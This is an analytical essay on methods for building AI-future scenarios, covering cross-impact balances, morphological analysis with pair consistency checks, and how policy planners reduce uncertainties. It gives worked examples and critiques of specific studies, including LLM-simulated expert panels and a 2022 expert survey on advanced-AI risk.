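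The taxonomy's ten groups of aspects form 45 pairs and 120 triples, and its roughly sixty individual aspects form nearly 1,800 pairs and more than 30,000 triples. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore suggest that assessors catalogue known threats and any others they can think up, and consider the combinations those threats involve, instead of going through the triples. In their example, advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system could together allow an AI to plan sophisticated attacks that no two of them would make possible.

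So assessors include a triple because somebody has described a threat that needs all three parts. This filter is sensible because it requires a mechanism, not just a possible combination, and it keeps the list short. It works less well for threats nobody has imagined yet, which are among those the framework is meant to uncover. A reviewer can check which columns of the matrix an assessor has worked through, but the framework provides no comparable list of triples.

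## Cross-impact balances and panels simulated by language models

The judgements in a cross-impact matrix can contradict one another because they are probabilities or a program has to convert them into probabilities. Cross-impact balances avoid this by scoring how strongly one thing promotes or hinders another and never converting the scores into probabilities. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed the method in 2001 and published a full description in 2006. The method produces a short list of scenarios whose parts support one another, but it doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. Filling in the scores still takes a lot of expert time, and in 2026 two researchers had a language model supply all of them.

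### How the scores work

The method uses *descriptors*, factors that each take one of a few listed states. For every ordered pair of descriptors, experts judge how strongly each state of the first promotes or hinders each state of the second, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. They should score only direct influences. If incidents lead to regulation and regulation slows growth, the experts score those two influences, and the calculation accounts for the indirect effect of incidents on growth.

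To test a scenario, the forecaster takes the state it assigns to each descriptor and adds up the scores that these states give to every possible state of every other descriptor. Write C_ij(k, l) for the score that state k of descriptor i gives to state l of descriptor j, and z_i for the state of descriptor i in the scenario. State l of descriptor j then receives the total

θ_j(l) = Σ_i C_ij(z_i, l).

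The scenario is *consistent* if, for every descriptor, the state it assigns has the highest total or ties for the highest.

*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) illustrates this with five people who influence one another's opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and only two are consistent. In one, all five are indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both scenarios although neither influences the other, so the method can reveal a dependence that nobody entered in the matrix.

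### An example with three descriptors

Suppose capability growth is slow or fast, incidents are rare or frequent, and regulation is light or strict. The scores below are illustrative and don't come from any expert. Each row shows how one state influences the states in the columns.

| | Growth: slow | Growth: fast | Incidents: rare | Incidents: frequent | Regulation: light | Regulation: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
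| **Growth: slow** | | | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| **Growth: fast** | | | −2 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| **Incidents: rare** | 0 | 0 | | | +1 | −1 |
| **Incidents: frequent** | +1 | −1 | | | −3 | +3 |
| **Regulation: light** | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 | | |
| **Regulation: strict** | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 | | |

Frequent incidents push strongly towards strict regulation. Fast growth pushes weakly against it, since a government may fear falling behind other countries, while slow growth gives legislators time to finish a law. The two scores in each pair sum to zero because whatever promotes one state hinders its opposite. Weimer-Jehle recommends this convention but proves it unnecessary, since adding the same number to both scores would not change the result.

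These are the totals for two of the eight possible scenarios:

| Descriptor | Slow growth, rare incidents, strict regulation | Fast growth, frequent incidents, light regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | slow: 0 + 2 = +2; fast: 0 − 2 = −2 | fast: −1 + 2 = +1; slow: 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Incidents | rare: 2 + 1 = +3; frequent: −2 − 1 = −3 | frequent: 2 + 1 = +3; rare: −2 − 1 = −3 |
| Regulation | strict: 2 − 1 = +1; light: −2 + 1 = −1 | **light: 1 − 3 = −2; strict: −1 + 3 = +2** |

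The slow-growth scenario is consistent because each of its states has the higher total. The fast-growth scenario is inconsistent on regulation, because frequent incidents promote strict rules more strongly than fast growth promotes light ones. The other six scenarios are also inconsistent, so the method reduces eight scenarios to one.

That result depends heavily on one judgement. In the consistent scenario, strict regulation leads light regulation by only two points, the smallest lead of the three descriptors. If slow growth had no influence on regulation, so that its scores for light and strict regulation were 0 instead of −2 and +2, rare incidents would make light regulation score higher than strict, and no scenario would be consistent. Two experts could easily disagree by that much. Weimer-Jehle defines a scenario's consistency as its smallest lead, and a forecaster should report this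 figure along with the scenario.

### Succession

A forecaster can find consistent scenarios by checking every combination or by *succession*. Succession starts from any scenario, moves each descriptor to the state with the highest total, and repeats this until nothing changes or the scenarios start to repeat. Starting from fast growth, rare incidents and light regulation, the example goes through these steps:

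1. Incidents become frequent.
2. Regulation becomes strict.
3. Growth becomes slow.
4. Incidents become rare, and nothing changes after that.

The steps have no dates, and the matrix doesn't specify whether a step takes a month or ten years, even though the sequence looks like a short history.

Five of the eight starting points lead to the consistent scenario, counting the scenario itself. The other three end in a cycle that alternates between "fast, rare, strict" and "slow, frequent, light". This cycle exists only because all three descriptors change at once, each based on the others' states one step earlier. If each step changes only the first descriptor found in the wrong state, checked in the order growth, incidents, regulation, all eight starting points lead to the consistent scenario.

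Weimer-Jehle describes four such rules for succession, including one in which only the descriptor under the most pressure changes. All four lead to the same consistent scenarios, but they can produce different cycles and different *weights*. A scenario's weight is the number of starting points that lead to it. Weights are not a reliable guide to probability, because they depend on the rule. In the example, changing the rule moves the weight from five out of eight to eight out of eight, even though the experts' judgements stay the same.

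Some cycles do have a sensible interpretation. If slow growth has no influence on regulation, the example can cycle through six steps: incidents become frequent, rules tighten, growth slows, incidents become rare, rules loosen and growth picks up again. Unlike a Bayesian network, cross-impact balances can represent such a loop directly. This suits AI forecasts because many of the expected relations are feedbacks.

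### What the scores leave out

The scores can't be incoherent in the way probabilities can. In the example, fast growth promotes frequent incidents, while frequent incidents hinder fast growth. Those two judgements would contradict each other if they were conditional probabilities for the same period, but both are reasonable as influences, and the method uses both.

Cross-impact balances don't tell the forecaster how likely a scenario is. Doubling every score in a matrix leaves its consistent scenarios unchanged, so weak influences give the same result as strong ones in the same proportions. An advantage is that experts can score every influence on regulation twice as generously as the influences on growth without affecting the result, since only the proportions among the scores for influences on the same descriptor matter.

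Salo and colleagues' objection that methods without probabilities can understate risk applies here too. In the example, the method discards the scenario with fast growth, frequent incidents and light regulation, which is probably the most dangerous of the eight. The scores show that this scenario is under pressure to change, but a legislature can debate a bill for years, and much of the harm could happen in the meantime. A forecaster who writes up only consistent scenarios describes states where the system might settle and leaves out the periods of change between them, which are often what people want an AI forecast to cover.

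### Effects of three descriptors

Because the method adds up influences one pair at a time, it can represent only some of the joint effects that two descriptors have on a third. For example, the scores can make a law pass only if there have been both an incident and a change of government. They do this by making the absence of either count more against the law than the presence of the other counts for it.

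It can't handle the pattern used earlier to show that pairs don't fix the whole, in which a law follows an incident or a pause but not both, and doesn't happen if there has been neither. Write a₁ for how far an incident puts "law" ahead of "no law", a₀ for the same lead when there is no incident, and b₁ and b₀ for the leads with and without a pause. The pattern requires

a₁ + b₀ > 0 and a₀ + b₁ > 0, but a₁ + b₁ < 0 and a₀ + b₀ < 0.

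Adding the first two inequalities shows that the sum of all four numbers must be positive, but adding the last two shows that it must be negative, so no set of scores can satisfy all the inequalities.

The standard fix is to add an auxiliary descriptor, here "both an incident and a pause have happened". Let an incident give "law" +1 and its absence −1, and likewise for a pause. Let the auxiliary descriptor give "law" −3 if both have happened and +1 if not. "No law" gets the same scores with the signs reversed. With neither event, the total for "law" is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. With one of them it is 1 − 1 + 1 = +1, and with both it is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, as the pattern requires.

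Weimer-Jehle proves that this works in general. These matrices can carry out the logical operations AND and NOT, which are enough to build any rule for a system with finitely many states. With enough auxiliary descriptors, the method can therefore represent any such system exactly, though he notes that the matrix may grow. A forecaster can also merge two descriptors into one, for example with the states "neither", "incident only", "pause only" and "both", and score the influence of each state. Either way, somebody has to suspect the three-way effect before the matrix can include it, and the proof doesn't help a forecaster work out which of several hundred triples to check.

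### A panel played by one language model

The number of scores also grows quickly. With 15 descriptors of three states each, there are 210 ordered pairs with nine scores each, for a total of 1,890. At two minutes a score, a panel would need 63 hours. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to do the scoring. The study is about Germany's energy transition up to 2050, not AI, and has not been peer reviewed.

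A single model played all five experts on the panel. Their fields were policy and regulation, technology and supply, infrastructure and markets, society and behaviour, and the European and global context. The prompts told the model to have the experts challenge one another and avoid agreeing too quickly, then to record one consensus answer with reasons. It worked through the items in batches to stay within its context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

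The simulated workshop had five phases: settling the scope, choosing the descriptors, defining their states, scoring the influences, and setting the starting position for 2025 and some additional rules. The descriptors included policy stringency, public acceptance, the pace of permitting, grid development and the role of hydrogen.

One of the rules involves three descriptors. When public acceptance is high, fast permitting gives one extra point to strong grid development. A conditional score like this is another alternative to an auxiliary descriptor, and it is easier to understand. Ross and Ross describe only one such rule, although 15 descriptors form 455 triples.

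The model also gave each score a confidence level from 1 to 5, and the program drew the score at random from around the model's answer. The standard deviation was 0.2 at the highest confidence and 1.5 at the lowest, multiplied by a factor that rose to 1.5 by 2050. If all the scores affecting regulation in the three-descriptor example had the lowest confidence, light regulation would overtake strict regulation in about a quarter of the draws for the consistent scenario, even before the standard deviation widened. At the highest confidence, this would almost never happen.

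The confidence levels therefore strongly affect how varied the futures look, and they come from the same model as the scores. If the model is overconfident about German energy policy, the range of futures will be too narrow, and no later step would correct it.

### How the study handled shocks

Ross and Ross simulated 10,000 pathways, each a series of scenarios at five-year steps from 2025 to 2050, and applied two kinds of random shock to them. *Structural shocks* made new random changes to the influence scores in each period, to test whether a scenario stayed consistent if the panel had misjudged the influences. *Dynamic shocks* kept the scores fixed but changed the totals during succession, so that a descriptor could switch between two states with nearly equal totals. Part of each dynamic shock carried over into the next period, as the effects of a recession might.

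Both kinds are random variation around the panel's scores. Neither represents a particular event (such as a war that cuts off gas supplies) or a development that changes which factors matter. Ross and Ross acknowledge that their method doesn't model such breaks and would need fundamental changes to do so. This would be a large gap for AI, since many disagreements are about whether such a break will happen.

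Some descriptors, including policy stringency and public acceptance, also changed at random between periods, with agreed probabilities of staying in the same state or moving by one or two. Succession could not override these moves. The simulated panel judged that bad results on emissions would tighten policy more than good results would relax it. But if policy stringency moves only by its own random transitions, as Ross and Ross describe, this feedback can't affect policy in any of the 10,000 runs. In an AI forecast built the same way, incidents would not affect regulation, however high the experts had scored that influence.

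### What came out

The share of pathways in line with net zero grew towards 2050. Ross and Ross attribute this to the panel's scores, under which changes in policy, renewables and the grid increasingly supported that outcome. Strict policies and a high share of renewables also tended to occur together.

These shares are probabilities only within the model, since they depend on the scores and on the assumed size of the shocks. The confidence intervals that Ross and Ross plot around them measure only the uncertainty from running a limited number of simulations. With 10,000 runs, a 95% interval around a share of 50% extends only about one percentage point either way, and it would be just as narrow if every score were wrong. At six scenarios per run, the simulations could also reach at most 60,000 of the 3¹⁵ (about 14.3 million) possible combinations, so they could easily miss a rare but important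 one.

The language model then played ten stakeholders, including industry, trade unions and environmental groups, who compared four candidate pathways and chose one. Each stakeholder set its own weights for criteria such as feasibility and equity, and the program averaged the weighted scores. The instructions favoured pathways that reach net zero by 2050. An earlier screening had removed pathways with backsliding, late rushes or large jumps that lacked a credible story. The chosen pathway is therefore a preferred future, and its selection is no evidence that it is likely.

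In that pathway, emissions shift decisively in 2035, hydrogen plays a limited role throughout, and policy tightens in 2045. The story connects the tighter policy with a final push towards net zero, but in the simulation policy tightened because of a random transition. Ross and Ross warn that the causal language in such stories is an interpretation. Readers will probably remember the story better than the warning, and a language model can write a plausible story for almost any sequence of states.

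### Whether the simulated experts are any good

Ross and Ross report no comparison with real experts, so they don't show that energy specialists would choose similar descriptors or give similar scores, or that their approach produces scenarios as good as those from an ordinary workshop. This leaves little support for their claim that the approach could give poorer regions high-quality scenarios at almost no cost. Their claim that it takes days instead of months is easier to accept.

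The simulated discussions have the advantage of transparency. They run to more than 250,000 words, and anyone can look up the reasons given for a particular score, which is rarely possible after a workshop with people. But the model produced these reasons along with the score, and the score can be wrong even when the reasons are well argued.

Another weakness is that a single model plays all five experts. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five specialists with separate careers, because the characters draw on the same training data and are likely to share its mistakes. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the different experts. That would help, although models trained on much the same text may still make many of the same errors. A more informative test would be to have real specialists score a sample of the 210 pairs without seeing the model's answers.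 If the two sets of scores differed, the forecaster could run both through the same program to see whether the difference changes which scenarios are consistent.

### Use for AI

No published study seems to apply cross-impact balances to the development of AI itself. *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a page from ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart research centre where the method originated, describes the method as suitable for any subject but gives energy, climate and sustainability research as the typical fields. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a model of interacting global systems that uses the method and treats each system as a descriptor.

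The same mathematics would work for AI, but choosing the states would be harder. "Fast growth" in capabilities, for example, has to mean the same thing to everyone who scores its effect on regulation, and it has to keep that meaning for the whole forecast period. A pace that looked fast in 2023 may count as slow by 2028, and the label would then no longer describe the state that was scored.

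## A model of advanced AI with fourteen dimensions

In general morphological analysis, experts judge only whether two developments can happen together, which may be easier than scoring how strongly one influences the other. They check every pair of states in a model, and a program then discards each scenario that contains a pair they have ruled out. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, set out to apply the method to advanced AI, with fourteen descriptors and about 15 million scenarios. But the experts they surveyed rated each state on its own, so the model contains very little information about which states can occur together.

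### Ruling out pairs

Fritz Zwicky developed the method at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s, according to *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015). A forecaster chooses the descriptors, which Kilian and colleagues call *dimensions*, and lists a few states, or *conditions*, for each. Experts then carry out a *cross-consistency assessment*, judging every pair of conditions from different dimensions.

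Zwicky worked by hand and marked each pair as possible or impossible. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) describes a computer-aided version with three marks: a hyphen for a good fit, K for a pair that is possible but unlikely or borderline, and X for an impossible one. Direction and cause don't matter, so each pair needs only one judgement. The test is weaker than the one in cross-impact balances because the parts of a scenario must not exclude one another but don't have to support one another.

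Experts can rule out a pair because it is a contradiction in terms, because it conflicts with what they know about the world, or because they find it unacceptable. The last reason makes sense for choosing a policy, but forecasters should not use it, because unacceptable outcomes can still happen.

Ritchey also warns against ruling out a pair because of an indirect link. For example, an arms race makes international agreements less likely, and without agreements companies may lower their safety standards. An expert who rules out the pair "arms race" and "strong company standards" for this reason also excludes scenarios in which a government imposes strict standards on its own companies to protect its secrets.

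To see what one forbidden pair does, take four dimensions with three conditions each:

- **Capability:** low, moderate, AGI.
- **Takeoff:** slow, moderate, fast.
- **Developer:** individual, company, government.
- **International governance:** weak, moderate, strong.

Four dimensions with three conditions each form 3⁴ = 81 scenarios and 6 × 9 = 54 pairs of conditions from different dimensions. Suppose "low" means that AI stays about as capable as it is now, and "fast" means that a human-level system improves itself to superintelligence within days. These conditions can't both hold. Ruling out this pair removes the 3 × 3 = 9 scenarios that contain it, one for each combination of developer and governance.

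Suppose the experts also rule out a fast takeoff with strong governance, because governments couldn't set up an inspection regime in days. That pair also occurs in nine scenarios, but the three with low capability had already been removed, so ruling it out removes only six more and leaves 66.

If two dimensions have v and w conditions, forbidding one pair of conditions, one from each dimension, removes 1/(v × w) of the full grid. That share stays the same however many other dimensions the model has, so the number of scenarios removed grows as fast as the grid. The number of pairs to judge grows much more slowly, and Ritchey estimates that a few hundred judgements are enough for a grid of 100,000 scenarios.

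Once the impossible scenarios are gone, a forecaster can fix one or more conditions and see which others remain possible. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, compares this to a "what-if" laboratory. In the example, fixing a fast takeoff would rule out low capability and strong governance but leave open who the developer is.

### The grid and its size

Kilian and colleagues grouped their dimensions under technological transition (the first six below), the social setting (the next three) and control (the last five). The percentages are the average likelihood ratings from their survey.

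| Dimension | Conditions and average likelihood ratings |
|---|---|
| Capability | low 27%, moderate 62%, ecology of AI systems 66%, AGI 51% |
| Diffusion | decentralised 49%, several leading companies 66%, centralised 38% |
| Takeoff | slow 33%, moderate and uncontrolled 55%, moderate and competitive 55%, fast 45% |
| Paradigm | current 50%, new 60%, hybrid 72% |
| Accelerant | more efficient use of existing computers 56%, new insight 71%, embodiment or new data 54% |
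| Timeline | under 20 years 42%, 20 to 40 years 66%, over 40 years 43% |
| Race dynamics | cooperation 37%, isolation 49%, monopolies 63%, arms race 67% |
| Dominant risk | misuse 62%, failures 74%, structural change 61% |
| Technical safety risk | goal misalignment 74%, power-seeking 65%, inner misalignment 57% |
| Safety techniques | current ones scale 42%, new ones needed 69%, custom ones for each system 53% |
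| Developer | coalition of states 38%, country 60%, company or other institution 70%, individual 31% |
| Region | US and Western Europe 78%, Asia-Pacific 54%, elsewhere 27% |
| International governance | weak 44%, moderate 49%, strong 43% |
| Company safety governance | weaker 39%, moderately stronger 54%, strong 49% |

Four dimensions have four conditions and ten have three, so the number of scenarios is 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544, the figure Kilian and colleagues give. They mention 47 conditions in the text but list 46 in the table and the appendix. The number of scenarios also fits 46, because a 47th condition in any of the fourteen dimensions would raise it to at least 18.9 million.

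In a forum comment from the planning stage, Kilian wrote that without rankings the output would be in the "tens of millions of options". That is a little high for the final grid, but it may have been right at the time, since his comment lists five paradigms instead of three, and five would give 25.2 million scenarios. Rankings can't reduce the number, though, because a low rating makes a condition less likely but leaves every scenario that contains it in the grid.

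Forbidden pairs can reduce the number of scenarios. The 91 pairs of dimensions contain 981 pairs of conditions, which a panel could judge in about 33 hours at two minutes each. Forbidding just one pair, low capability with a fast takeoff, would remove one sixteenth of the grid, or 944,784 scenarios. A fifteenth dimension with three conditions would add 138 pairs to judge and triple the number of scenarios to 45.3 million. The same forbidden pair would then remove 2.8 million.

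### The survey

Kilian and colleagues invited staff of AI companies and universities, machine-learning researchers, and analysts of emerging technology, some of them in defence and intelligence. They also recruited through online forums on AI alignment and conferences on existential risk. They received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact, which many experts found harder to judge. Respondents described their own knowledge as basic, intermediate or expert. Ratings from those with basic knowledge varied widely, while those from the other two groups stayed closer to the average.

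The survey's worksheet, *AI Alternative Futures*, offered five grades of likelihood, from "highly unlikely" (0–10%) to "highly likely" (91–100%). The grades for impact ranged from greatly increasing security to greatly decreasing it. In the published results, a high impact score means danger. For example, an arms race scores 0.86 and international cooperation scores 0.13.

Respondents had to rate each condition independently because Kilian and colleagues planned to evaluate the dependencies separately. As a result, the likelihoods can't be treated as probabilities. For example, the first advanced AI can come from only one region, barring a joint project, yet the ratings for the three regions add up to 159%. Each dimension's total is between 136% and 216%. Kilian and colleagues concede that some conditions are not mutually exclusive, but this can't explain the totals for region or timeline.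 *AI Alternative Futures*, the online call for participants, told respondents that the exercise was not about prediction. The ratings are best read as a rough order of plausibility within each dimension, although the published paper often reports them as percentages.

### How the ratings became scenarios

Kilian and colleagues scored each pair of conditions by averaging the two conditions' ratings. AGI has a likelihood of 51% and a competitive takeoff 55%, so the pair receives 53%, although the two together can't be more likely than AGI alone. Averaging gives a pair too high a likelihood whenever its two ratings differ.

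More important, the average does not reflect how the conditions relate. Low capability and a fast takeoff would score 36% together, although the definitions make that combination impossible. A slow takeoff and an individual developer are compatible but would score only 32%.

The cross-consistency assessment should have caught the impossible pairs. The call for participants described a plan to rank the consistency of each pair, and Kilian hoped to hold a workshop on them. The published paper includes a step for removing inconsistent pairs, but its only example is a condition paired with itself. It reports 1,120 pairs after this step, more than the 981 that exist, so the list probably contains duplicates. Nothing suggests that anyone judged each of the 981 pairs.

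A clustering algorithm, k-means, then sorted the pairs into four groups with similar scores, and Kilian and colleagues matched each condition to one of them. Two conditions could therefore end up in the same scenario because respondents found them about equally likely and dangerous, even if neither made the other more likely. The four resulting scenarios are:

- **Balancing Act:** countries turn inward, AI stays limited, and advanced systems are more than 40 years away.
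- **Accelerating Change:** a few very large companies compete, and the technology develops faster than institutions can adapt.
- **Shadow Intelligent Networks:** general abilities emerge from many connected AI agents.
- **Emergence:** a fast takeoff follows an arms race, within 20 years and outside the West.

Averaging also makes detailed scenarios look too likely. Adding a condition to a scenario can never raise its probability, but it can raise the average. Kilian and colleagues rate Emergence "somewhat unlikely", which means 11% to 40% on the survey's scale. If its fast takeoff (45%), centralised diffusion (38%) and timeline of under 20 years (42%) were independent, all three would happen together about 7% of the time, before counting the other eleven dimensions. The three probably make one another more likely, which would raise the figure, but nobody estimated by how much.

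Kilian and colleagues also calculated correlations, which are the closest the study comes to modelling relations. Between dimensions, the correlation was 0.994 for dominant risk and technical safety risk, and −0.9 for accelerant and international governance. But they got one value for each dimension by averaging its conditions, and the average of a slow and a fast takeoff doesn't describe any takeoff. A network algorithm also sorted the conditions into two groups, one with weak governance, an arms race and a fast takeoff, and the other with cooperation, strong governance and a long timeline. Conditions in the first group have impact ratings of 0.53 or more, and those in the second have ratings of 0.56 or less, so the algorithm may only have separated, almost exactly, the conditions that respondents rated more dangerous from those they rated less dangerous. A correlation between ratings is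 also no evidence that one event would change the chance of another.

Kilian and colleagues call their method a variation on general morphological analysis, which is where their grid comes from. But no expert judged pairs of conditions, so the study is closer to a survey of 46 separate conditions, sorted by score into four stories. Because no expert estimated how any condition affects another, it is not a cross-impact analysis, although *Risk assessment at AGI companies* cites it as one.

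### What the experts thought

In the ratings of single conditions, Kilian and colleagues report more uncertainty about a single powerful AI agent, confidence in environments with many agents, and greater concern about alignment failures.

The uncertainty about a single agent comes from middling or low ratings for AGI (51%), a fast takeoff (45%) and centralised diffusion (38%). Kilian and colleagues see a decline from earlier surveys, but they didn't ask the same people the same questions twice. An average near 50% can also hide a split between respondents who are sure of an idea and those who think it is wrong. Despite their doubts about its likelihood, respondents rated a fast takeoff the most dangerous of all the conditions, at 0.88.

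The evidence on many agents is weaker. It comes mainly from the 66% for an "AI ecology", which the paper defines as a digital ecosystem of interacting AI systems. But the worksheet described the same condition as human to superhuman ability in narrow domains, with Eric Drexler's model of "comprehensive AI services" as an example. Someone could think such ability very likely without having any particular expectations about interacting agents.

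Alignment failure has the highest likelihood of the three, at 74%. This is the likelihood that goal alignment remains the main unsolved safety problem, not that a catastrophe occurs. Power-seeking is the more striking result, because few conditions scored so high on both likelihood (65%) and impact (0.84). Recruiting through alignment forums probably raised both figures. The answers also date from 2022, when Kilian and colleagues counted DeepMind's Gato and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 among the latest milestones, so the timelines are no guide to what experts expect now.

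### A study that judged the pairs

In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) carried out the assessment that the AI model lacks. They imagined human technology a thousand years from now to help astronomers decide what signs of alien technology to look for.

Their first grid has three dimensions: the economy (scarcity or non-scarcity), politics (rule by one, few, all or none) and society (hierarchical or distributed). These options form 16 scenarios and 20 pairs of options from different dimensions. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote short arguments for and against the consistency of each pair. The researchers corrected its mistakes and scored each pair from 0 to 3, so humans made the final decisions, unlike in the simulated panel on German energy.

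They discarded pairs with a score of 0 or 1. Discarding one such pair, rule by one person in a distributed society, removed two of the 16 scenarios. In all, they discarded eight pairs, which left three scenarios: scarcity and hierarchy under one ruler, scarcity and hierarchy under a few rulers, and a distributed society without scarcity under the rule of all. Four of the twelve accepted pairs appear in none of these scenarios, because no condition in the remaining dimension fits both conditions in the pair.

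Haqq-Misra and colleagues report that Claude saved them a lot of time but made some errors. They don't give an error rate, and they didn't have anyone score the pairs without reading Claude's arguments first. A well-written argument could have influenced a close decision. With so few pairs, a single changed score could add or remove a scenario.

### Impossible, or only unlikely

A score of 1 meant low consistency, not impossibility. The researchers set a stricter threshold for a second grid, which had 360 technological scenarios. They kept only pairs with the top score, excluding even those with "moderate" consistency. This removed 50 of 113 pairs and left 11 scenarios. A short list suited the researchers because they wanted a varied set of examples and made no claims about likelihood. In a forecast, the same threshold would effectively give many possible futures a probability of zero.

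If experts forbid 20 pairs that each have a 1% chance of occurring, the discarded scenarios could have a combined probability of up to 20%. They may also include the ones that matter most. In the earlier example, the experts ruled out strong governance with a fast takeoff because inspections can't be set up in days, but governments might have set them up years before. Forbidding that pair removes from the grid the situation many advocates of international agreements are working towards.

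The number of surviving scenarios also depends heavily on how strict the experts are. If they forbade 5% of the pairs in the fourteen-dimension grid at random, about 142,000 scenarios would survive on average. At 10% about 1,000 would survive, and at 20% probably none. Real judgements are less scattered, because experts tend to forbid opposite extremes, so more scenarios survive. The technology grid kept 11 scenarios where random exclusions would have left about one. Still, a slightly stricter panel could end up with a very different set of scenarios.

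A forecaster can test this by marking doubtful pairs K and running the program twice, first with those pairs allowed and then with them excluded. Ritchey notes that models of the distant future often keep many scenarios, since forecasters can confidently rule out few developments. If a long-range AI model keeps only a handful, the forecaster has probably ruled out too many pairs.

### Combinations that fail only as a triple

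Pair tests can also miss impossible scenarios. Suppose a slow takeoff means at least 25 years from a paradigm's first systems to advanced AI, and the forecast starts in 2022. A slow takeoff can end within 20 years under the current paradigm if that paradigm began around 2012. A new paradigm can produce advanced AI within 20 years if the takeoff is fast, and it can have a slow takeoff if the timeline is longer. So each pair is possible, but a new paradigm, a slow takeoff and a timeline of under 20 years can't all occur together. In Kilian and colleagues' grid, missing this one triple would leave 419,904 impossible scenarios.

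The grid contains 12,856 triples of conditions, which would take a panel about 429 hours to judge. Checking whole scenarios is more practical, once the pair test has made the list short enough. Haqq-Misra and colleagues did something similar when they combined the three scenarios from their first grid with the 11 from their second. They judged the 33 combinations as wholes, rejected 17, and merged similar ones among the rest to reach ten. The 17 rejections don't show how often triples fail. Nobody had judged the 136 pairs that link the two grids, so some of the rejected combinations may have contained a pair that would have failed the pair test.

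Such a check would not narrow the AI model's scenarios enough to help. Ritchey says a cross-consistency assessment typically removes 90% or even 99% of a grid, but removing 99% of Kilian and colleagues' grid would still leave about 151,000 scenarios. Someone would have to choose a few of them on other grounds, such as their importance for policy.

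## How policy planners reduce many uncertainties to a few scenarios

Policy planners need few enough scenarios to discuss in a workshop, and they usually choose them for their usefulness to a decision, regardless of probability. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reduced 25 uncertainties about advanced AI to five scenarios this way. It discarded some combinations because they looked impossible and others because they mattered less to policymakers, so a scenario missing from the final set isn't necessarily unlikely.

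### From 25 uncertainties to five scenarios

The planners worked from August 2024 to April 2025. They began by listing uncertainties that could change large decisions, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign an international agreement. They count 25, although their published tables list 22. They kept nine and defined each as an event:

- **Useful agents:** AI agents reliably carry out common office tasks of more than five steps.
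- **Automated research:** AI agents can make AI research and development at least three times as fast.
- **Guardrails:** safeguards are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse.
- **Scalable alignment:** developers know how to make AI systems share their goals even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work.
- **Narrow US lead:** the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
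- **Clear front-runner:** one developer is at least a year ahead of all others.
- **Open weights:** anyone can download a very large model.
- **Rivalry:** the American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to outpace each other.
- **Agreement:** at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt binding limits on AI development.

The planners dropped distant causes, such as a global recession, and factors that mostly follow from others, such as job losses. They wanted the remaining nine to influence one another as little as possible, which they call "causal independence". This is hard to achieve, and the planners themselves note several links between factors. Open weights make misuse more likely and a clear front-runner less likely, a large American lead could keep rivalry from escalating, and rivalry could lead developers to cut corners on safety.

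Dropping a factor that influences several others can also leave those others correlated, and planners then have to model the correlation. For example, poor security at AI companies makes it more likely both that a powerful model's weights leak and become open, and that China catches up and narrows the US lead. Suppose security has a 50% chance of being poor. Suppose also that the probability of open weights is 60% if security is poor and 20% if it is good, and that the probability of a narrow US lead is 70% if security is poor and 30% if it is good. If planners leave security out, learning that the weights are open raises the probability of a narrow lead from 50% to 60%, even if neither influences the other.

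Nine events make 2⁹ = 512 scenarios. The planners looked for pairs and triples of outcomes to discard, and they describe four:

| Discarded combination | Reason | Scenarios removed |
|---|---|---|
| No automated research, no scalable alignment | Alignment matters less without very capable AI | 128 |
| Rivalry, no automated research | Governments would not see AI as a security priority | 128 |
| Open weights, no large-scale misuse | Misuse is more relevant to policy | 128 |
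| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no agreement | The outcomes contradict one another | 64 |

Some scenarios contain more than one of these combinations, so the four exclusions together leave 210.

Only the last exclusion is based on a contradiction, and it removes more than the planners seem to have intended. A clear American front-runner can't have a narrow lead over China. But if a Chinese developer is a year ahead, the American one is behind, which counts as a narrow lead under the definition above because it is less than a year ahead. The exclusion therefore removes every future with a clear Chinese front-runner and no agreement. (The planners' explanation also reverses their definition, describing a narrow lead as one of at least a year.) They allow a clear front-runner and a narrow lead together when there is an agreement, perhaps because an international project could then be the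 front-runner. A test of pairs alone would miss this contradiction too.

Ruling out rivalry without automated research is debatable. Governments could start a race because they expect automated research, before anyone has achieved it. In the centre's Arms Race scenario, a state-backed training run produces the leap in automation. A list of events without dates doesn't show whether the race or the automation came first.

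The planners say they excluded open weights without misuse to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it was unlikely. In their notation for this exclusion, however, the guardrails fail, which would remove the misuse scenarios they meant to keep. The exclusion involving alignment also makes little sense if taken literally, because alignment would then be solved in every future without automated research. The planners probably just ignored alignment in those futures.

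The planners reduced the remaining scenarios to about ten by grouping them by story. One story, which fits 24 of the 210 scenarios, combined automated research, a narrow US lead and no agreement. The planners wrote separate scenarios for open weights or scalable alignment only where they thought these would change the story enough to matter for a decision. They acknowledge that this lost some of the finer variations.

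About 20 outside experts and senior fellows reviewed the drafts. In the first version of Arms Race, competition led to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that a long stand-off was also possible, so the planners wrote both endings. War is not one of the nine events, so the original 512 combinations did not distinguish between these endings.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each:

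- **Plateau:** progress slows. Useful AI spreads gradually, or criminals use open models for a wave of cyberattacks.
- **Big AI:** a few companies dominate. Their agents drive economic growth, or the companies become too powerful for governments to challenge.
- **Arms Race:** the US and China compete for an advantage, which ends in war or a lasting stand-off.
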